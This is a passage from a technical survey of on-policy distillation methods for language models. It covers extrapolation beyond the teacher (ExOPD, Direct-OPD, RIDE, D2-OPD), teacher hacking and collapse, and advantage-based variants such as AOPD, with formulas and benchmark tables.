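This is a policy gradient in which $\delta_t$ is the reward for each token. Practitioners usually drop the later terms, which amounts to a discount factor of zero, and weight each token by its own $\delta_t$. With the prefixes held fixed, this shortened update is the exact gradient of the divergence at each prefix. If the student can match the teacher everywhere, the shortened and full updates have the same end point, where every $\delta_t$ is zero. If the student is too small to do so, the shortened update does not train it to avoid openings that lead to text where it differs most from the teacher.

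*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) distinguishes the teacher's score, $\log\pi_T$, from the weight, which is that score minus the student's log-probability. The subtraction works as an entropy bonus. Without it, the student would put all its probability on the token the teacher rates most probable.

Two methods established the approach in 2023. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, by Agarwal and colleagues, introduced GKD, and *MiniLLM*, by Gu and colleagues, used the reverse KL divergence. Both train a student on its own text, so that it learns what to do after the kinds of mistake it makes. In October 2025, a post by Kevin Lu and Thinking Machines Lab presented the version with a discount factor of zero as a practical recipe. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes how widely developers now use it. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from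 more than ten specialised teachers this way. Qwen3's developers reported that, for their small models, the method needed about a tenth of the GPU hours of reinforcement learning and gave better results.

In *Finding the Evidence*, Xiao, Han and colleagues (2026) found that a fifth of the tokens carried about 80% of the total weight when a 4-billion-parameter teacher scored a 1.5-billion-parameter student's text. Many of these tokens were intermediate results to which the student assigned a high probability and the teacher a low one. But differences in style and accumulated earlier errors also produce large log-ratios. Xiao and colleagues therefore trained only on tokens where the student's predictions were uncertain and on tokens with similar internal representations, about 36% of the text. This raised the pass rate on a code benchmark from 51.3% to 57.1% and most mathematics scores by a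 point or two.

### Imitation or improvement

The weight $\delta_t$ is zero when the student matches the teacher, so on-policy distillation trains the student to imitate the teacher. The teacher's policy shift, the log-ratio of the trained teacher to its earlier version, measures what training changed in the teacher and doesn't depend on the student. The table reuses the three-token example from ADPA and adds a student that is already better than the teacher, assuming that token 2 is the right choice.

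| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher before training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Teacher after training | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Policy shift, whatever the student | −0.18 | +0.41 | −0.69 |
| Distillation weight, student at 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | −0.18 | +0.41 | −0.69 |
| Distillation weight, student at 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distillation weight, student at 0.20, 0.75, 0.05 | +0.92 | −0.51 | 0 |

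For a student that starts as a copy of the untrained teacher, the two signals agree at first, and the distillation weight then fades as the student catches up. When the student is better than the teacher, distillation penalises the right token because the teacher assigns it a lower probability than the student does.

This fits one of two conditions for successful distillation in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (ICML 2026). The teacher must have abilities that the student didn't acquire in its own training, and a higher score alone is not enough. The other condition is that the two models reason in compatible ways.

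### G-OPD: turning up the reward

Yang and colleagues connect the two signals by adding and subtracting the log-probability of a third model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Minimising the divergence is then the same as

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_T(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

On-policy distillation is therefore reward maximisation with a KL penalty. The reward is the log-ratio of the teacher to the reference model, and reward and penalty have equal weight. Any model can serve as the reference, since it cancels. Yang and colleagues' generalised version, G-OPD, multiplies the reward by a factor $\lambda$, and the reference then matters. By the usual solution, the optimum is

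$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\Big(\frac{\pi_T(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big)^{\lambda}.$$

At $\lambda = 1$, this target is the teacher. Below 1, it lies between the reference and the teacher, and above 1 it lies beyond the teacher, a setting Yang and colleagues call ExOPD. AlignDistil used the same target in 2025 with a DPO-trained teacher. It also had the same gap between the optimum for whole responses and the target that token-by-token training reaches.

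With a zero discount, the weight on each token becomes

$$A_t = \log\frac{\pi_T(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)} + (\lambda-1)\log\frac{\pi_T(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

as *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) writes it. The first term is ordinary distillation. If the reference is the teacher's earlier version, the second is a fraction of the policy shift, and it is still there when the student reaches the teacher. In the three-token example, $\lambda = 1.25$ moves the target from 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 to 0.47, 0.49 and 0.04, so token 2 overtakes token 1.

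Yang and colleagues used GRPO to train two teachers from Qwen3-4B, one for mathematics and one for code, then distilled both back into the original model. The scores are averages over four mathematics and three code benchmarks.

| Model | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Teacher for the subject | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| Teacher after 100 more steps of reinforcement learning | 46.9 | – |
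| One teacher, $\lambda = 1$ | 46.5 | 60.8 |
| One teacher, $\lambda = 1.25$ | 48.0 | 62.1 |
| Both teachers, $\lambda = 1$ | 46.4 | 60.6 |
| Both teachers, $\lambda = 1.25$ | 47.7 | 62.0 |

After 50 steps of distillation with the larger reward, the student scored higher than its teacher, and higher than the teacher did after 100 more steps of reinforcement learning. The margins are small, and Yang and colleagues chose $\lambda = 1.25$ based on results on these same benchmarks. When they trained the teachers for longer, the lead in mathematics shrank to 0.3 points with one teacher, though in code it was 1.2. Responses grew longer as $\lambda$ rose, and at $\lambda = 1.5$ training could become unstable, which they attribute to the student optimizing for tokens with extreme log-ratios. *REOPD* (2026) makes the same criticism of using a single $\lambda$ for all tokens and adds that each new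 setting needs its own value.

With a 30-billion-parameter teacher, $\lambda = 1.25$ raised the mathematics average from 23.1 to 25.4 for a 1.7-billion-parameter student and from 42.6 to 45.3 for a 4-billion-parameter one. The reference was the student's starting model, so the reward mixed the effects of the teacher's training with every other difference between a large model and a small one. In a test with a smaller teacher whose earlier version was available, using that version as the reference gave consistently better results. The Sokoban experiment with log-ratios had suggested the same.

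### Direct-OPD: a small teacher for a larger student

G-OPD still aims at a point on the line from the reference model through the teacher. If the student is better than both, the target is worse than the student. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, remove the teacher's probabilities from the target and keep only the policy shift. Their purpose is to save computation. A large model has to write many long responses during reinforcement learning, so they train a small model instead and transfer the change to the large one.

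Let $\pi_{T_0}$ be the small teacher before reinforcement learning, $\pi_T$ the same model afterwards, and $\pi_S$ the student's starting model. Direct-OPD maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_T(y \mid x)}{\pi_{T_0}(y \mid x)}\Big] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_S).$$

This is again the penalised problem, with the policy shift as the reward and the student's starting model as the reference, so the solution is

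$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_S(y \mid x)\Big(\frac{\pi_T(y \mid x)}{\pi_{T_0}(y \mid x)}\Big)^{1/\alpha}.$$

If the teacher were the exact optimum for a reward $r$ under a penalty of strength $\beta$, its log-ratio would be $r/\beta$ minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The student's optimum would then be $\pi_S\,e^{r/(\alpha\beta)}$ after normalisation, as if the student had trained on $r$ itself. In the three-token example, Direct-OPD with $\alpha = 1$ moves the better student's token probabilities from 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05 to 0.13, 0.85 and 0.02. Ordinary distillation would lower its probability for token 2 to 0.45.

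In practice, Feng and colleagues use the shift at each token, $r_t(v) = \log\pi_T(v \mid s_t) - \log\pi_{T_0}(v \mid s_t)$, with a zero discount. At every prefix of the student's text, they take the set $S_t$ of the 16 tokens that the student finds likeliest and rescale their probabilities to sum to one, which gives $\bar p_t$. The update is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\sum_{v\in S_t}\bar p_t(v)\,r_t(v)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(v \mid s_t)\Big] - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_S).$$

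The first part is almost the same as ADPA's gradient. Unlike ADPA, Direct-OPD scores fresh text throughout training, its KL penalty applies at the same prefixes as the reward, and its teacher can be smaller than the student.

### The same formula at decoding time

With a zero discount, each prefix is a separate problem. Ignoring the restriction to 16 tokens, the solution is $\pi_S(v \mid s)\,(\pi_T(v \mid s)/\pi_{T_0}(v \mid s))^{1/\alpha}$, normalised over the vocabulary. For $\alpha = 1$, this is the distribution that proxy tuning samples from. Proxy tuning (*Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) leaves a large model unchanged and adds to its logits the logits of a small tuned model minus those of its untuned version. Adding logits multiplies probabilities, so the two formulas agree.

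Feng and colleagues list proxy tuning among methods that reuse a model's weights, but it combines output probabilities, which makes it the closest relative of their method, Direct-OPD. Proxy tuning needs no training, but it has to run three models for every token it generates. Direct-OPD trains the student once, and the student then runs alone. The student can fail to fully match the formula for combining probabilities, or, through shared parameters, apply what it learned at prefixes where nobody evaluated the teachers. Comparing the two methods would show how much the training adds, but the main experiments compare Direct-OPD with distillation and reinforcement learning.

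### What a zero discount leaves out

As with AlignDistil's target, sampling token by token from the per-prefix formula doesn't reproduce the optimum for whole responses. The zero-discount update credits a token only with its own shift, while the full objective would also count all the later shifts that token leads to.

A soft advantage already accounts for later tokens, but, as with ADPA, it assumes that the teacher will write them rather than the student. Suppose a small teacher often makes mistakes in algebra, and reinforcement learning has taught it to try numbers instead. Its shift for a token that begins an equation might then be −0.3. A larger student begins an equation and solves it correctly, and the later tokens earn a total of +0.7 because the small teacher would probably have failed there. The full return for the first token is +0.4, but the zero-discount update uses only the −0.3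 and so discourages the approach that suits the student better. Feng and colleagues present the zero discount as a practical approximation to the full objective.

### An adaptive penalty

The policy shift comes in arbitrary units. A teacher trained under a weak penalty has larger log-ratios than one trained under a strong penalty on the same reward, and the two checkpoints don't reveal which it was. The right $\alpha$ therefore varies between pairs of teacher and student. Feng and colleagues adjust it after every batch:

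$$\alpha \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\alpha\,(1+0.01\,\mathrm{sgn}(\bar r)),\;0.5,\;2.5\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average shift over the batch, weighted by the student's probabilities. A positive average tightens the penalty by 1%, and a negative one loosens it by 1%. Going from 1 to the upper limit takes at least 93 steps out of a typical 300.

The average shift is negative for a student identical to the untrained teacher and positive for one identical to the trained teacher. The rule therefore gives the student more freedom while it resembles the untrained teacher and less once it resembles the trained one. In the experiments, the average moved towards zero after an initial phase. The rule can do harm when the average is negative because the student has drifted into text where the shift is mostly noise, since it then weakens the penalty that would bring the student back.

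### What a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher can add

The main teacher pair was R1-Distill-1.5B and JustRL-1.5B, which is R1-Distill-1.5B after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The scores are accuracies on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher before reinforcement learning | 28.5 | 24.0 |
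| Teacher after reinforcement learning | 51.3 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, before → after Direct-OPD | 48.3 → 58.3 | 36.8 → 43.2 |
| R1-Distill-7B, before → after Direct-OPD | 56.7 → 63.1 | 40.5 → 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, before → after Direct-OPD | 72.5 → 77.6 | 65.6 → 68.8 |

Qwen3-4B improved although it started more than 20 points above the trained teacher. Ordinary on-policy distillation from the same teacher lowered R1-Distill-7B from 56.7 to about 50 on AIME 2024, close to the teacher's 51.3, as expected from imitation. This comparison is the best evidence that the policy shift contains information the teacher's probabilities don't. A second teacher pair with different training data gave similar gains on AIME 2024, of 10.7 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 4.9 for R1-Distill-7B.

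Feng and colleagues also checked whether the students came to resemble the teacher anyway. R1-Distill-7B did, as its most likely tokens increasingly overlapped with those of the trained teacher. The overlap stayed lower in transfers to the Qwen3 students. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so ten points amount to three problems. All the students are also Qwen models or descend from one, so the results provide little evidence about transfer between unrelated models.

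The transfer to Qwen3-1.7B took about four hours on eight A100 processors, or 32 GPU hours, excluding the teacher's training. In a fuller comparison, 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning took about 160 hours on 32 processors for the 1.5B model and 320 hours for the 7B model. Training the small model and transferring the shift therefore took about half as much compute as training the large one directly, and it gave a better 7B model for the same number of steps. The saving is much larger if the teacher pair already exists or serves several students.

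### Text that neither teacher would write

A log-ratio can be large even if both probabilities are tiny. If the untrained teacher gives a token a probability of 0.00001 and the trained one gives it 0.0001, the shift is +2.30, more than five times the shift of token 2 in the example. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model mainly on text the model generates, so on text that is very unlikely under both versions, the difference between them is a side effect of shared parameters, and whether it favours better answers is untested. A student trained to maximise the shift may still learn to produce such text, because the shift can be large there.

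Long responses make this worse, since each token can take the student's text further from anything the teachers would have written. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on responses cut off at different lengths. After 40 steps, the version trained on 6,000 tokens had moved further in the direction of the shift than the one trained on 2,000, but it scored 45.6 on the two competitions together, against 48.8 for the shorter version. The shorter version had also changed its behaviour well beyond the first 2,000 tokens, so it lost little from the cut-off. In tests with fixed penalties, a higher average shift sometimes came with lower accuracy, and the best $\alpha$ differed between pairs.

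Interpreting the policy shift as a reward is also less exact than the formulas imply. Neither Feng and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues used a KL penalty when training their own teachers, so the shift gives a direction of change that worked for the teacher rather than a measured reward.

### Extrapolating in hidden states

In the autumn of 2026, several groups returned to aiming beyond the teacher and asked why it so often fails. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination*, attribute the failures to sampling noise. ExOPD computes its weight only at the token the student sampled. Even when the student matches the teacher, the extra term still varies with that token, and its variance grows with $(\lambda-1)^2$. In their measurements, the total variance at a given prefix rose 12.6-fold between $\lambda = 1$ and $\lambda = 2$.

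Their method, RIDE, extrapolates the model's hidden states, which are the vectors that each layer computes for each token. The student starts as a copy of the teacher before reinforcement learning. All three models read the student's text, and at each layer the target for the student's vector $h$ is

$$h^* = h_T + (\lambda-1)(h_T - h_{T_0}),$$

where $h_T$ and $h_{T_0}$ are the vectors of the trained and untrained teacher. The student minimises its squared distance from the target. Nothing in this calculation depends on which token comes next, so that source of noise disappears. Li and colleagues also argue that log-probabilities hide much of what training changed. The 512 directions that have the least effect on the model's output held 79.8% of the change in the last hidden state, measured by squared length, but accounted for only 30.0% of the change in the logits.

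The experiments used four teachers, each trained by reinforcement learning from the student's starting model. Both kinds of extrapolation used $\lambda = 1.25$. The scores are averages over three sets of competition problems and three training runs.

| Method | R1-Distill-1.5B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 39.00 | 62.82 | 6.99 | 15.13 |
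| Teacher | 55.30 | 65.59 | 13.01 | 17.96 |
| On-policy distillation, sampled token | 52.90 | 59.24 | 1.08 | 12.90 |
| ExOPD | 49.87 | 48.75 | 6.95 | 12.22 |
| Matching the teacher's hidden states | 54.50 | 62.01 | 10.94 | 17.33 |
| RIDE | 56.38 | 66.07 | 13.33 | 18.30 |

RIDE was the only method to beat the teacher on average, though on three of the four models the margin was within one standard deviation between runs. ExOPD fell below its teacher every time, which contradicts Yang and colleagues' results. The discrepancy may be partly due to how much the teachers had improved. Yang and colleagues' mathematics teacher had gained 30 points, while three of the four teachers here had gained between 2.8 and 6. But noise from extrapolation can't fully explain ExOPD's results, because ordinary distillation on sampled tokens also left three of the four students worse than before.

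The noise argument applies to updates that use only the sampled token. Averaging over the likeliest candidates, as Direct-OPD does, removes most of the same noise while still using output probabilities. The stronger reasons to use hidden states are that they contain information missing from the logits, and the results of a control experiment. When Li and colleagues replaced the change from the untrained to the trained teacher with a random vector of the same length, R1-Distill-1.5B scored 55.04, barely above the 54.50 from matching the teacher and below RIDE's 56.38, so the direction of the change matters. However, the student must have the same architecture and starting point as the teacher, which rules out transfer from a small model to a large one.

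### D2-OPD: a limit on the distance

Fang, Wang and Pei (2026), in *D2-OPD*, keep the output probabilities and change how far the target may move. With a fixed $\lambda$, the distance between target and teacher depends on how large the log-ratios happen to be at a prefix. A setting that barely moves the target at one point can send it far away at another. D2-OPD builds a target $q$ separately at each prefix:

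$$q(a \mid s) \propto \pi_T(a \mid s)\,e^{b(s)\,d(s,a)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_T) \le \epsilon.$$

Here $d$ is the direction and $b$ is the strength, which the algorithm lowers wherever the target would break the limit $\epsilon$. The calculation covers the teacher's 16 most likely tokens. The student then learns the target through the forward divergence, because the reverse divergence gives almost no gradient for a token to which the student assigns a very low probability.

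The direction combines two log-ratios, the teacher's policy shift and the log-ratio of the teacher to the student's starting model. Fang and colleagues first subtract each log-ratio's average under the teacher. They then give the second a weight of $\sigma_T^2/(\sigma_T^2+\sigma_S^2)$, where $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of the first and $\sigma_S^2$ that of the second, so the log-ratio with the smaller variance counts for more.

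The limit is loose enough that, with $\epsilon = 1$, a token to which the teacher gives probability 0.05 can have a target probability of up to 0.56, and one at 0.001 can reach 0.22. The default settings also allow $b$ to go as high as 19. If the policy shift alone set the direction in the three-token example, the target could put nearly all its probability on token 2 without breaking the limit, whereas ExOPD at $\lambda = 1.25$ gives that token 0.49. D2-OPD is thus far more aggressive than ExOPD at most prefixes, and more cautious only where the teacher gives a token almost no probability.

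The table shows average scores on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, an easier competition. No separate earlier version of the 30B teacher was available, so the student's starting model took its place.

| Method | Qwen3-8B teaching 4B | Qwen3-4B teaching 1.7B | Qwen3-30B teaching 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 19.58 | 4.84 | 27.35 |
| On-policy distillation | 27.57 | 14.22 | 38.91 |
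| ExOPD | 32.08 | 20.02 | 33.78 |
| Direct-OPD | 34.11 | 18.26 | 44.51 |
| D2-OPD | 47.19 | 22.31 | 46.27 |
| Teacher | 77.80 | 34.67 | 78.44 |

In the last column, ExOPD and Direct-OPD have the same direction, and their targets are identical if $\lambda = 1/\alpha$. The 10.7-point gap between them must therefore come from how strongly each pushes in that direction or from implementation details. This supports Fang and colleagues' view that distance should be controlled separately.

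Their ablations on the first pair suggest, however, that extrapolation contributes more to the gain than the limit does. Removing extrapolation lowered the score from 47.19 to 34.22, while removing the limit lowered it only to 43.30. Even with a target set past its teacher, every student scored far below that teacher. The exaggerated target may help mainly by making a weak student improve faster in one pass through the data. Each score comes from a single training run, and Fang and colleagues used a different limit, $\epsilon = 4$, for the third pair.

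### A teacher made from the model itself

The two models needed for extrapolation can both come from the student's own training. In *RISE* (2026), a model trains by reinforcement learning for one phase. The log-ratio of the updated model to an anchor, initially the starting model, then gives the direction in which to extrapolate. The algorithm multiplies this log-ratio by a factor above 1, adds it to the anchor's log-probabilities and distils the result back into the model on responses the model has just written. The factor shrinks towards 1 over the run, so the last rounds hardly extrapolate.

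Linghua Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Last Loop*, finds a direction inside a single model. A looped language model passes each token through the same stack of layers several times, four in this case, and one can read next-token probabilities after every pass. If $P_1$ and $P_4$ are the probabilities after the first and last passes, the teacher is

$$\pi_T(a \mid s) \propto P_4(a \mid s)\Big(\frac{P_4(a \mid s)}{P_1(a \mid s)}\Big)^{0.5}.$$

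This distribution has the form of ExOPD's target with $\lambda = 1.5$. But the log-ratio of $P_4$ to $P_1$ shows the effect of further computation rather than of training on a reward, so the derivation of the soft advantage doesn't cover it. The justification is empirical, since sampling from this distribution without any training had raised the accuracy of the looped model Ouro-1.4B-Thinking on AIME 2024 from 50.83% to 59.17% in earlier work.

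Because such a teacher has no information about correct answers, the method, ELGO, combines it with GRPO. Each token's weight is the response's GRPO advantage plus 0.01 times the log-ratio of the teacher's probability for that token to the student's. The teacher term distinguishes among tokens within a response, while the verifier is used to separate correct responses from incorrect ones. The teacher term also provides a signal when the responses in a group are all correct or all wrong, in which case GRPO provides none.

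If the algorithm rebuilt the teacher from the current model at every step, each extrapolation would build on the last. If the first pass stayed fixed and the student caught up with the teacher every round, the log-ratio would grow by half each round, reaching almost 58 times its original size after ten. Zhang therefore computes the teacher from a frozen copy of the model and replaces the copy only when the student has nearly matched the teacher.

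After 100 steps, ELGO averaged 64.20 on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 62.32 for GRPO alone and 61.15 for the model before training. It scored highest of the methods on each benchmark, though Zhang used one model and one random seed. Zhang did not test GRPO combined with distillation from the plain last pass, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from extrapolation and how much from adding any token-level signal to the verifier's.

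## Advantages measured against the student's own policy, autumn 2026

On-policy distillation, Direct-OPD and ADPA all score tokens with a teacher's probabilities, although the student has to finish the response. In autumn 2026, several groups measured how much this matters and designed signals that depend more on the student's own policy.

### One token, three advantages

The earlier word problem has two possible openings, setting up an equation or trying small numbers. The table now includes probabilities for a strong teacher and a small student that often makes algebra mistakes.

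| | Equation | Trying numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Student's probability of this opening | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Teacher's probability of this opening | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Chance of success if the student continues | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Chance of success if the teacher continues | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Advantage under the student | −0.40 | +0.10 |
| Advantage under the teacher | +0.05 | −0.20 |
| Advantage under the best unpenalised policy | 0 | 0 |
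| Log-ratio, teacher to student | +1.39 | −1.39 |

The best unpenalised policy would write the correct answer after either opening, so neither changes its chance of success. The same is true of most prefixes when only the final answer counts, because an optimal policy can correct nearly any mistake later. The soft advantage is more informative because the KL term penalises unlikely corrections, but it is still calculated as if the penalised optimum writes the rest.

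The advantage under the student predicts the effect of a small change to the student. If the student opens with the equation slightly more often and otherwise stays the same, its success rate falls from 0.50. The teacher's advantage could still be the better guide over a long training run if the student also learns to finish the equation. Which advantage to use therefore depends on how much of the teacher's later behaviour the student can learn, and how soon.

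### What one teacher token is worth

Li, Hou and colleagues measured how much a student gains when a teacher writes part of its solution (*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, 2026). They took 40 failed attempts by Qwen3-1.7B at ten problems that a 4-billion-parameter teacher had solved in all four tries. At about 5,900 positions where the two models had different most likely tokens, the teacher wrote the next token and the student then continued. As a control, the student continued from the same positions without help and succeeded 9.91% of the time.

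| Tokens written by the teacher | Gain over the student alone, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 |
| 16 | 3.25 |
| 128 | 16.51 |
| All the rest | 79.68 |

Nearly all of the teacher's lead on these problems thus depends on the teacher writing much of the text that follows. Repeated corrections can close most of the gap, however. On 200 randomly chosen problems, replacing the student's token with the teacher's at about 90% of their disagreements, or about 408 times per response, raised accuracy from 28.4% to 74.5%, close to the teacher's 76.9%. With only about 25 replacements per response, choosing positions by KL divergence gave accuracy 18.1 points higher than choosing them at random. But the features that Li and colleagues tested barely predicted which single replacement would help. Together, these features ranked a helpful replacement above an unhelpful one 55% of the time, compared with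 50% for guessing.

Following the teacher can also make a student's answer worse. In *When to Follow the Teacher*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) took 512 responses and, in each, replaced the token where student and teacher differed most with the teacher's most likely token. This turned a wrong answer into a right one in 9.6% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 9.8%. They did not include a control in which the student rewrote the rest without the teacher's token, so both figures include some changes due to chance. Still, the test shows no net benefit from following the teacher at a single point.

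Training on many such tokens doesn't reliably solve the problem. When Li and colleagues ran standard on-policy distillation on several pairs of models, the students increasingly agreed with their teachers where they had originally disagreed, but accuracy sometimes stalled or fell.

### Teacher hacking and collapse

A distillation loss measures only agreement with the teacher, so it can keep improving while the student gets worse at the task. Tiapkin and colleagues study this in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (2025). Teacher hacking is the counterpart of reward hacking. A teacher only approximates the behaviour people want, and a student can exploit the teacher's errors. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) measures the problem as the student's error against the true target minus its error against the imperfect teacher. Where the teacher's errors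 dominate, a larger student may be no better. The measure requires the true target, which is available only in controlled experiments.

*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* reports an extreme case in which Qwen3-4B taught Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the student's own text. The loss converged as smoothly as in a successful run, but by the end 99.4% of the student's responses hit the limit of about 8,000 tokens and 38% were severely repetitive. Only 2.1% of the teacher's responses hit that limit, and none were severely repetitive. The student's accuracy on competition problems rose from 0.2% to 5.4%, far below the teacher's 19.6%.

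The cause was visible before training began. The researchers ranked the untrained student's responses by their average log-ratio of teacher to student, and the top tenth were longer and more repetitive than the rest and almost never correct. This is probably because once a passage has repeated several times, almost any language model gives another copy the highest probability. The teacher would rarely start such a loop, but it gives a high probability to continuing one the student has started. How well a teacher writes is therefore a poor guide to how well its probabilities score a student's writing.

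Two remedies did not require changing the teacher. Ignoring responses that reached the length limit raised average accuracy on four competitions from 10.16% to 13.24%, though only about a tenth of responses still contributed to training. Starting from a student that had already learned from written solutions raised average accuracy to 16.38%, because that student rarely produced loops. The experiments cover only small models and mathematics.

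In the successful runs, distillation made the student answer correctly more often but did not enable it to solve new problems. The untrained student solved 73 competition problems at least once, with up to 1,024 attempts at some of them, while the two trained students solved 65 and 63 with 256 attempts per problem. Giving the trained students more attempts might have narrowed the gap, but manual checks found no problem that only a trained student had solved.

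### Penalties without a floor

Log-ratios have no lower limit. If the student writes a token with probability 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.00001, the weight on that token is −9.9, enough to swamp hundreds of ordinary tokens. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SAVOR*, start from an earlier remedy called TOP-D, which replaces the teacher with a mixture of teacher and student. With $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ for the copy of the student that wrote the batch, the reward for a token becomes

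$$g_t = \log\Big(1-\alpha+\alpha\,\frac{\pi_T(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}\Big).$$

This can't fall below $\log(1-\alpha)$. At $\alpha = 0.3$, the penalty of −9.9 shrinks to −0.36, while a token five times as likely under the teacher as under the student still gets +0.79, down from +1.61.

For each batch, SAVOR chooses the largest $\alpha$ that keeps the estimated KL divergence between student and mixture below 0.02. A second condition limits the worst 5% of rewards to −0.5, but it never affected the choice because $\alpha$ stayed below 0.27, where no reward can fall below −0.31. Because the target stays close to the student, SAVOR can also train on each scored batch two or three times before sampling new text.

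Zheng and colleagues distilled a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into Qwen3-1.7B-Base and averaged accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. Plain distillation reached 10.50%, TOP-D 15.41%, and SAVOR 17.78% with two passes per batch and 19.36% with three. Under plain distillation, the entropy of the student's next-token probabilities fell from 1.24 to as low as 0.13, and accuracy peaked halfway through training. With three passes, SAVOR matched TOP-D's final accuracy using a third of the teacher's scoring and 28% less time. Each figure comes from a single training run. TOP-D also normalises its rewards differently from plain distillation, so the floor may not explain all of TOP-D's gain.

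A floor limits how negative a single token's score can be, but it doesn't change the score's sign, so in the word problem the student would still learn to open with the equation.

### Advantage-Based On-Policy Distillation

Sabbaghi and colleagues let the student's own success determine the sign. Ordinary distillation with the forward KL divergence maximises $\sum_a \pi_T(a \mid s)\log\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ at each prefix of the student's text, which promotes every token in proportion to the teacher's probability. Their method, AOPD, multiplies each term by the token's advantage under the student:

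$$J_{\mathrm{AOPD}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}\Big[\sum_a \pi_T(a \mid s_t)\,A^{S}(s_t,a)\,\log\pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)\Big],$$

averaged over positions. $A^S = Q^S - V^S$ is the ordinary advantage, with $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ writing the rest of the response. In the word problem, the equation gets a weight of $0.80 \times (-0.40) = -0.32$ and trying numbers gets $0.20 \times 0.10 = +0.02$. AOPD therefore discourages the opening that ordinary distillation promotes.

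AOPD uses the same advantages as a policy gradient but weights them by the teacher's probabilities instead of the student's. The teacher therefore determines which tokens get the most weight, and the verifier's rewards determine whether each token becomes more or less likely.

Measuring $A^S$ directly would mean trying each of the teacher's tokens and having the student finish the response every time. AOPD avoids this with importance weights. For a response with reward $R$, each position contributes

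$$(R-b)\Big[\frac{\pi_T(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}\log\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) - \sum_a \pi_T(a \mid s_t)\log\pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $b$ is the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. The ratio in the first term converts an average over the student's tokens into an average over the teacher's. Since the average reward after token $a$ is $Q^S(s,a)$, the first term averages to $\sum_a\pi_T\,(Q^S-b)\log\pi_\theta$. The second sum doesn't depend on the sampled token, so it averages to $(V^S-b)\sum_a\pi_T\log\pi_\theta$. Subtracting one from the other removes $b$ and leaves the objective.

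The estimate is right on average but noisy for any one response. If the student tries numbers, success lowers the probability of the equation, which the student never attempted, and failure raises it. These changes settle at the correct weights only over many responses. The update to every token still depends on a single final reward, as in GRPO, so AOPD provides no direct evidence about where a response went wrong.

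Large importance weights would add more noise, so Sabbaghi and colleagues cap the ratio at 4 and apply the same cap in the second sum. A token that the student writes with probability 0.001 is therefore treated as if the teacher gave it a probability of at most 0.004, so AOPD can hardly introduce a token that the student almost never writes.

The method requires a verifier and the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position, but no extra responses, value network or process reward model.

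### Does a small step help?

Sabbaghi and colleagues compare what one small update does to the student's reward. Suppose each method maximises its objective minus $\frac{1}{\eta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{old}}\,\|\,\pi)$, with a small step size $\eta$. The average student advantage of the new policy's choices at a prefix is then

$$\frac{\eta}{1+\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_T}[A^S] \;\text{ for distillation,} \qquad \frac{\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_T}[(A^S)^2]}{1+\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_T}[A^S]} \;\text{ for AOPD.}$$

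The first can be negative even when the teacher is much better than the student, but the second can't be, because its numerator is an average of squares and its denominator is positive for small steps. In the word problem with $\eta = 0.1$, one step of distillation lowers the student's success rate from 50.0% to 47.3%, while one step of AOPD raises it to 51.3%. AOPD can also improve a student that already equals its teacher, whereas ordinary distillation leaves such a student unchanged.

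Adding a separate reward term to distillation doesn't guarantee improvement either. For any fixed weight on the distillation term, Sabbaghi and colleagues construct a two-step task where the teacher is better than the student, but a small update on the combined objective makes the student worse.

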